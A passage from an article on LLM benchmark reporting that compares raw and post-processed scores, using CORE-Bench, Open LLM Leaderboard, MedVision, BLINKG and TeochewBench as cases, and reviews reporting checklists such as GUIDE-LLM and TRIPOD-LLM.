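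These errors had mattered little when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, because few agents got far enough to trigger them. A fault that appears only with stronger agents is a good reason for a late correction. The zero-width interval would have been a fault even if nobody had tested Opus 4.5, and the developers could have described and fixed it without knowing who would benefit. That is probably the best test of a late correction's legitimacy, and a rule fails it if the only justification is the score it produces.

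A legitimate correction can still make a comparison unfair if only one system receives it. In May 2026, the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* showed a manually checked score for the top agent and no other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which like the top agent ran in Claude Code, was second with an automatic score of 62.2%. The top agent led by 15.6 points on automatic scores, but by 33.3 points if readers compared its checked score with Sonnet's automatic one. It ranked first even without the manual check, and weaker agents would probably have gained less from one, but the leaderboard gave no checked scores for them to show how much less.

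The more thorough correction came in June 2026 in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which examined accepted answers as well as rejected ones. Language models flagged suspicious steps in the agents' logs, and people inspected the flagged cases. The review found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, including grading errors in seven. It also found 20 tasks, four of them among those 15, in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing the task's paper. In one, the agent only had to count rows in an existing file. The December post had concentrated on unsolved tasks, where such shortcuts don't show up.

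The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15, added 10, and revised the grading script. It then ran 20 agent configurations on the resulting 39 tasks.

| Agent | Original tasks, automatic | Original tasks, checked by hand | Revised tasks and script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 77.8% | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own software | 42.2% | not reported | 82.1% |

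On the original tasks, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent was 36 points with automatic grading, and 53 points if the manual corrections are applied only to Claude Code's score. On the revised benchmark, the lead was under 8 points, a difference of three tasks. The tasks and the runs both changed, so the smaller lead can't be attributed to fairer grading alone.

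## Reporting raw and processed scores together

In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked why a strong model had done so badly in mathematics, in an Open LLM Leaderboard discussion thread titled *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The maintainers replied that the model gave good answers but did not copy the format of the worked examples in the prompt, so the scorer marked them wrong. They defended this rule, arguing that users need models that can follow an example, for instance to write data in a given layout, and that the penalty also exposes models that have overfitted to one format. SandInTheDunes objected that a good answer is "what counts for real world users".

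The following month, ChuckMcSneed raised the same problem in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* and got a softer reply. The maintainers said the test assessed both mathematics and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but that they were considering a looser format to focus on mathematics. In February 2025 they switched to Math-Verify.

*LLM-judge output parsing*, part of the documentation for MedVision, a benchmark of measurements on medical images, argues against strict scoring. A model that measures a tumour correctly but puts the numbers in a box instead of the required tags gets no credit, so the score doesn't distinguish poor measurement from poor formatting. For a similar reason, Lyu and Chang and colleagues separated gains in formatting from gains in mathematics when they measured the effects of training.

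A single strict score doesn't separate mathematical errors from formatting errors. A score of 60% could come from a model that always follows the format and solves 60% of the problems, or from one that solves 90% and follows the format two times in three. The first model needs to get better at mathematics, while the second may only need a different prompt.

A strict score also measures instruction following narrowly, because it covers only one format. The leaderboard required answers to end with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that hardly any user's software needs. A model that fails to copy that phrase from examples might still fill in a form correctly when a user asks.

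### An example with two models

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 arithmetic questions. The prompt includes an instruction to end with a line containing only "ANSWER:" and a number. The raw score gives credit only for a correct number on such a line. Three further steps produce the processed score. Invalid answers count as wrong in both scores.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 70.0% | 57.0% |
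| Invalid answers before processing | 6.0% | 24.0% |
| Step 1: take the last answer after "ANSWER:" or "the answer is", or in a box | 38 gained, 2 lost | 178 gained, 3 lost |
| Step 2: delete units and commas | 25 gained, 0 lost | 12 gained, 0 lost |
| Step 3: have a second model read the replies that are still invalid | 5 gained, 0 lost | 11 gained, 0 lost |
| Processed score | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Invalid answers after processing | 0.8% | 1.4% |

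"Gained" means that a mark changed from wrong to right, and "lost" means the reverse.

Model A leads by 13 points on the raw score, but the processed scores are practically tied. Model A is the better choice for someone whose software reads the "ANSWER:" line, but someone who reads the replies in a chat window or can write a better parser has no reason here to prefer either model.

The table lists gains and losses separately because the net change can hide how many marks a step alters. A step that gains 40 marks and loses 38 alters 78 marks but adds only two correct answers, a net effect that could easily be due to chance. Step 1 gained 38 marks for Model A and lost two, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

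A gain may be a false acceptance even when a step shows no losses. Step 2 can't lose marks because it is a normalisation rule, and step 3 can't because it only affects replies that had no credit. Someone therefore has to read the replies whose marks changed. In this example there are at most 274, few enough to read them all.

If the report gives the share of invalid answers, readers can recompute the scores with a different denominator rule. Dividing each raw score by the share of valid answers gives 74.5% for Model A (70.0/0.94) and 75.0% for Model B (57.0/0.76). These similar scores suggest that format explains most of the 13-point gap between the raw scores.

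A report should give both raw and processed scores for every system it compares. ArcheType gives scores with and without hand-written rules for its own system, but not for DoDuo.

### Choosing the rule for the raw score

Even a raw score usually requires extracting the answer from the reply, because any model that shows its working would score close to zero if whole replies were compared with the reference. In practice, a raw score is the score under the simplest extraction rule that makes sense for the task, so a report has to state that rule.

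The best rule for the raw score is usually to accept only the exact format that the prompt asked for. The score then measures how often a model answers correctly in the requested format. If the prompt didn't specify a format, a strict rule penalises correct answers that don't match what the evaluator's code expects, and the score measures neither mathematics nor instruction following.

The report should print the pattern itself, because a name such as `strict-match` can stand for several.

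A stricter raw scoring rule also widens the gap between the two scores, because it leaves more answers for post-processing to recover. A 20-point gap on one benchmark and a 5-point gap on another therefore don't show that models followed instructions better on the second. Comparisons between models are more reliable when they use the same benchmark and the same raw and processed scoring rules.

### MedVision's strict and tolerant reports

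MedVision publishes two reports for each task. In the strict report, an answer counts only if a regular expression finds it between the required tags. For the tolerant report, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model re-reads every reply to find answers in other formats. The same code computes the metrics for both reports, so they differ only in which answers they include.

MedVision calls the second model a judge, but it works as an extractor, since it sees neither the image nor the reference answer. It has to quote the sentence in the tested model's reply that states the answer. The software then looks for this quotation in the original reply and reads the digits from the quotation, so a number the tested model never wrote can't enter the results.

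The table shows how many replies from 18 models had no readable answer. The last column gives the share of rejected replies in which the second model found an answer.

| Task | Replies | No answer found, strict | No answer found, tolerant | Rejected replies recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 23.0% | 10.3% | 55% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | 9.9% | 62% |
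| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 76% |

More than half of the replies that the strict rule rejected contained an answer. The effect varied greatly between models. On tumours and lesions, the share of Llama-3.2-11B's replies with a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. A different model had the most rejected replies on each task, so a model's format compliance on one task may be a poor guide to its compliance on another.

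These percentages count the answers that the software could read, whether or not they were accurate. Llama-3.2-11B nearly always gave a size, but its sizes may have been far from the true ones. A full two-score report would also compare the measurement errors before and after re-reading. MedVision's software computes these errors for both reports, but the published summary of the effect of re-reading covers only how many answers the software could read.

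The software keeps every answer that the regular expression found, so re-reading can add answers but never change existing ones. This protects the published results from errors by the second model. But if the regular expression extracted the wrong number, both reports contain the same mistake.

Because the second model failed on about 0.4% of the replies, MedVision describes the measured improvement as a minimum. This assumes that every quoted sentence gives the final answer. If a reply breaks off halfway, the second model might quote an intermediate measurement instead. MedVision also checks how often the second model agrees with the regular expression on replies that both can parse, but those replies are probably the easiest ones.

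The tolerant report divides the remaining failures into replies in the wrong format and replies without an answer. This is more useful than a single count of invalid answers because a better extractor can help only with replies in the wrong format. MedVision advises users to check whether replies without an answer reached the token limit, since a model that ran out of tokens may have been able to measure correctly.

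The second model's output can vary between runs, even with identical settings and hardware, because of small numerical differences in the software that runs it. MedVision therefore recommends publishing the model's saved output instead of expecting others to reproduce it.

### Expert marks in BLINKG

Comparing two automatic scores can show that processing matters, but not which score is more accurate. *BLINKG* (Castedo, Iglesias and colleagues, 2026) added a third score, from experts who marked the same outputs by hand.

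One study tested six models on a step in building knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Each model received data files and an ontology, a formal vocabulary for describing the data, and had to fill in a table that matched the two. The benchmark has three scenarios. The first uses small, simple files, the second uses public-transport data whose column names resemble the ontology, and the third uses Spanish procurement records whose structure and wording differ from the ontology's.

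The automatic scorer accepted an answer if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.8 on any of three measures. The processed scores come from outputs with extra spaces, incoherent fragments and columns from other tasks removed. The table below shows some of the F1 scores.

| Scenario, task and model | Experts | Raw | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, template for naming each item, o3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
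| 3, matching property in the ontology, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3, matching property in the ontology, GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| 2, condition for linking two records, o3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1, location of the value in the source file, Llama 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 3, location of the value in the source file, GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Cleaning works as intended in the first two rows, where it brings a score that was far too low closer to the experts' score. In the third row, it changes GPT-4o's score from 0.19 too low to 0.35 too high. In the next two rows, it moves the score further from the experts' score, raising it for o3 and lowering it for Llama.

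The last row is the most worrying, because the raw and processed scores nearly agree and both are badly wrong. The answers in this task were paths to elements inside a long XML file. Paths to different elements can share most of their text, which may be why the similarity rule accepted so many wrong answers. A small gap between raw and processed scores therefore doesn't show that either is right. Evaluators should also hand-mark a random sample that includes replies whose marks didn't change after processing.

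Averaged over the six models, the processed scores differed from the experts' by 0.16 in the first scenario, 0.19 in the second and 0.36 in the third. Castedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 because it brought the automatic scores closest to the experts', so the differences would probably be somewhat larger on new outputs.

Cleaning raised GPT-4o's score from 0.07 to 0.61, but the paper describes the cleaning only in general terms and scores its steps together, so readers can't tell whether the change came from deleting fragments or removing columns. Counts of gains and losses for each step would have helped to separate their effects.

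### Keeping both versions of each output

An evaluator who publishes only one score can keep the raw outputs so that the other score can be calculated later. *TeochewBench* (Wu, 2026) tests translation from Teochew, a Chinese language variety, into Mandarin and English. Wu kept the raw and processed versions of 7,800 translations by 13 models but reported only one set of scores.

The processing removed surrounding spaces, any reasoning before the answer, one label at the start (such as "Translation:") and matching quotation marks around the text. The prompt had told the models not to add labels or quotation marks, so removing them corrected failures to follow that instruction. The metrics ignore everything except letters and digits, so only removing the labels and reasoning could have changed the scores. Anyone with the stored outputs could measure the effect by scoring the raw and processed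 versions.

Stored outputs also make it easier to correct the references. For 34 of the 300 expressions, Wu separated alternative translations and editorial notes that had been mixed together in the reference. The stored translations stayed the same, so the models did not have to run again.

A second score would have been most useful for Qwen3-4B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. It scored 3.28 out of 100, while the similar Qwen3.5-4B-Base scored 47.98. Wu found that Qwen3-4B-Base often repeated the prompt or produced endless tags, and warns that its score reflects poor instruction following as well as translation ability. A second score from a more tolerant extractor would help show whether some outputs contain a translation followed by unrelated text. If they do, the extractor could recover the translation, and if they don't, the two scores would be about the same.

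The early evaluation *ChatGPT* (2023) included a column for the number of answers that needed post-processing, which was relatively small overall. People extracted some of these answers by hand and corrected obvious misspellings, such as "negaitiv" for "negative". A count like this shows how many answers the evaluators changed, but readers also need the score from before the changes to tell how much the changes affected it.

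### Deciding the headline score in advance

Publishing two scores makes it easier to choose the more flattering one. In the example with two models, Model A's developers could advertise a 13-point lead, and Model B's developers could say their model was slightly ahead. Each claim would be correct for one of the scores, but a reader who saw only one claim would be misled.

Developers who publish a single score still choose a scorer, and readers can't see what the alternative would have given. The benchmark's owner can prevent much of this problem by deciding before testing which score will determine the ranking. Similarly, MedVision keeps its strict score as the published result and puts the tolerant report in a separate file with a different name.

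The right headline score depends on what the benchmark is for. A mathematics test should probably rank models by the processed score, if a hand-marked sample shows few false acceptances. A test of models that pass their output directly to other software should use the raw score, because an answer the software can't read is useless.

Reporting both scores works less well when researchers take scores from other papers, which may have used different processing rules or published only one score. Researchers should then compare raw scores with raw scores, and processed scores with scores processed the same way, even if that means leaving a system out of one column. On the CORE-Bench leaderboard, only the top agent had a manually checked score, so comparing it with the other agents' scores could mislead readers.

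A report can also confuse readers by giving a headline score for every combination of scoring choices. Two extraction rules, two denominator rules and two ways of comparing answers make eight scores. Reporting one raw and one processed score is clearer, with the counts readers need to work out some of the others.

### What reporting standards require

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, June 2026) introduced the GUIDE-LLM checklist, the standard that covers post-processing most directly. Under item E.2, researchers should describe any relevant post-processing, such as filtering out answers in the wrong format or converting units.

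Feuerriegel and colleagues started with 29 possible checklist items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item on a five-point scale, and the organisers then merged, reworded or removed some of them. In the second round, 80 experts voted on whether to include each remaining item. The final checklist contains the 14 items that more than two-thirds of the experts supported. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept it short because long checklists can encourage people to tick boxes without giving useful information. They also acknowledge that the expert panel overlapped with the paper's authors.

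The explanation of E.2 covers more than the item itself. According to it, researchers should report how they dealt with missing or malformed answers, whether they made corrections by hand or with a script, whether they excluded any data, and how they chose an answer if the model generated several. But it doesn't require the results without post-processing, so a paper can comply without showing how these steps affected its findings. Sharing code is one of the 14 core items, while sharing transcripts is optional.

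Two completed checklists show how much the answers can vary. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), one of the two, answers E.2 in one line. The scorer read whole numbers and took the most common answer, or the lower category in a tie. All the final answers were complete and within the permitted range. A short entry may be enough when no answers are missing.

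In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how good or bad winning or losing money would feel, and to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. For ratings, their software took the last number in a chat model's reply, but the first number in the output of a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. It discarded any list of the wrong length. In the main experiments, 33 ratings and 39 choices were missing because the software could not read them. Marks and Vollberg corrected extraction errors with a script and also published the original replies.

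They also came close to reporting raw and processed scores together. For the base model, they first analysed all 4,626 ratings that the software could read, then removed 269 suspicious ones, most of which repeated the amount of money in the question. This raised the average predicted feeling about a £5 gain from 41 to 43, on a scale up to 50, and the strength of feeling about a £5 loss from 32 to 33. The main finding, that the model rated gains more strongly than losses, did not depend on the filter.

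*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for research on public administration, also asks researchers to report, as part of a minimum standard, how they processed, parsed and cleaned a model's output. It warns that omitting this information hides how often the model failed to follow instructions. Reporting the share of invalid answers would address that concern more directly than describing the processing code.

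Medical researchers often use TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models in health care. The online version selects items to suit a study's design and task. The completed copy in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) includes items on how researchers designed their prompts, what data they used to develop them, and who or what labelled the data. Other entries refer to the study's structured outputs and yes/no decisions.

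NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary.

Medical papers often omit information even more basic than their post-processing rules. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology, describes methods and reporting in the field as highly variable and attributes this to a lack of standard guidelines. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often left out details of prompts and model set-up and seldom shared code. Benchmark documentation has similar gaps. The cybersecurity audit found that half of the settings it checked were undefined.
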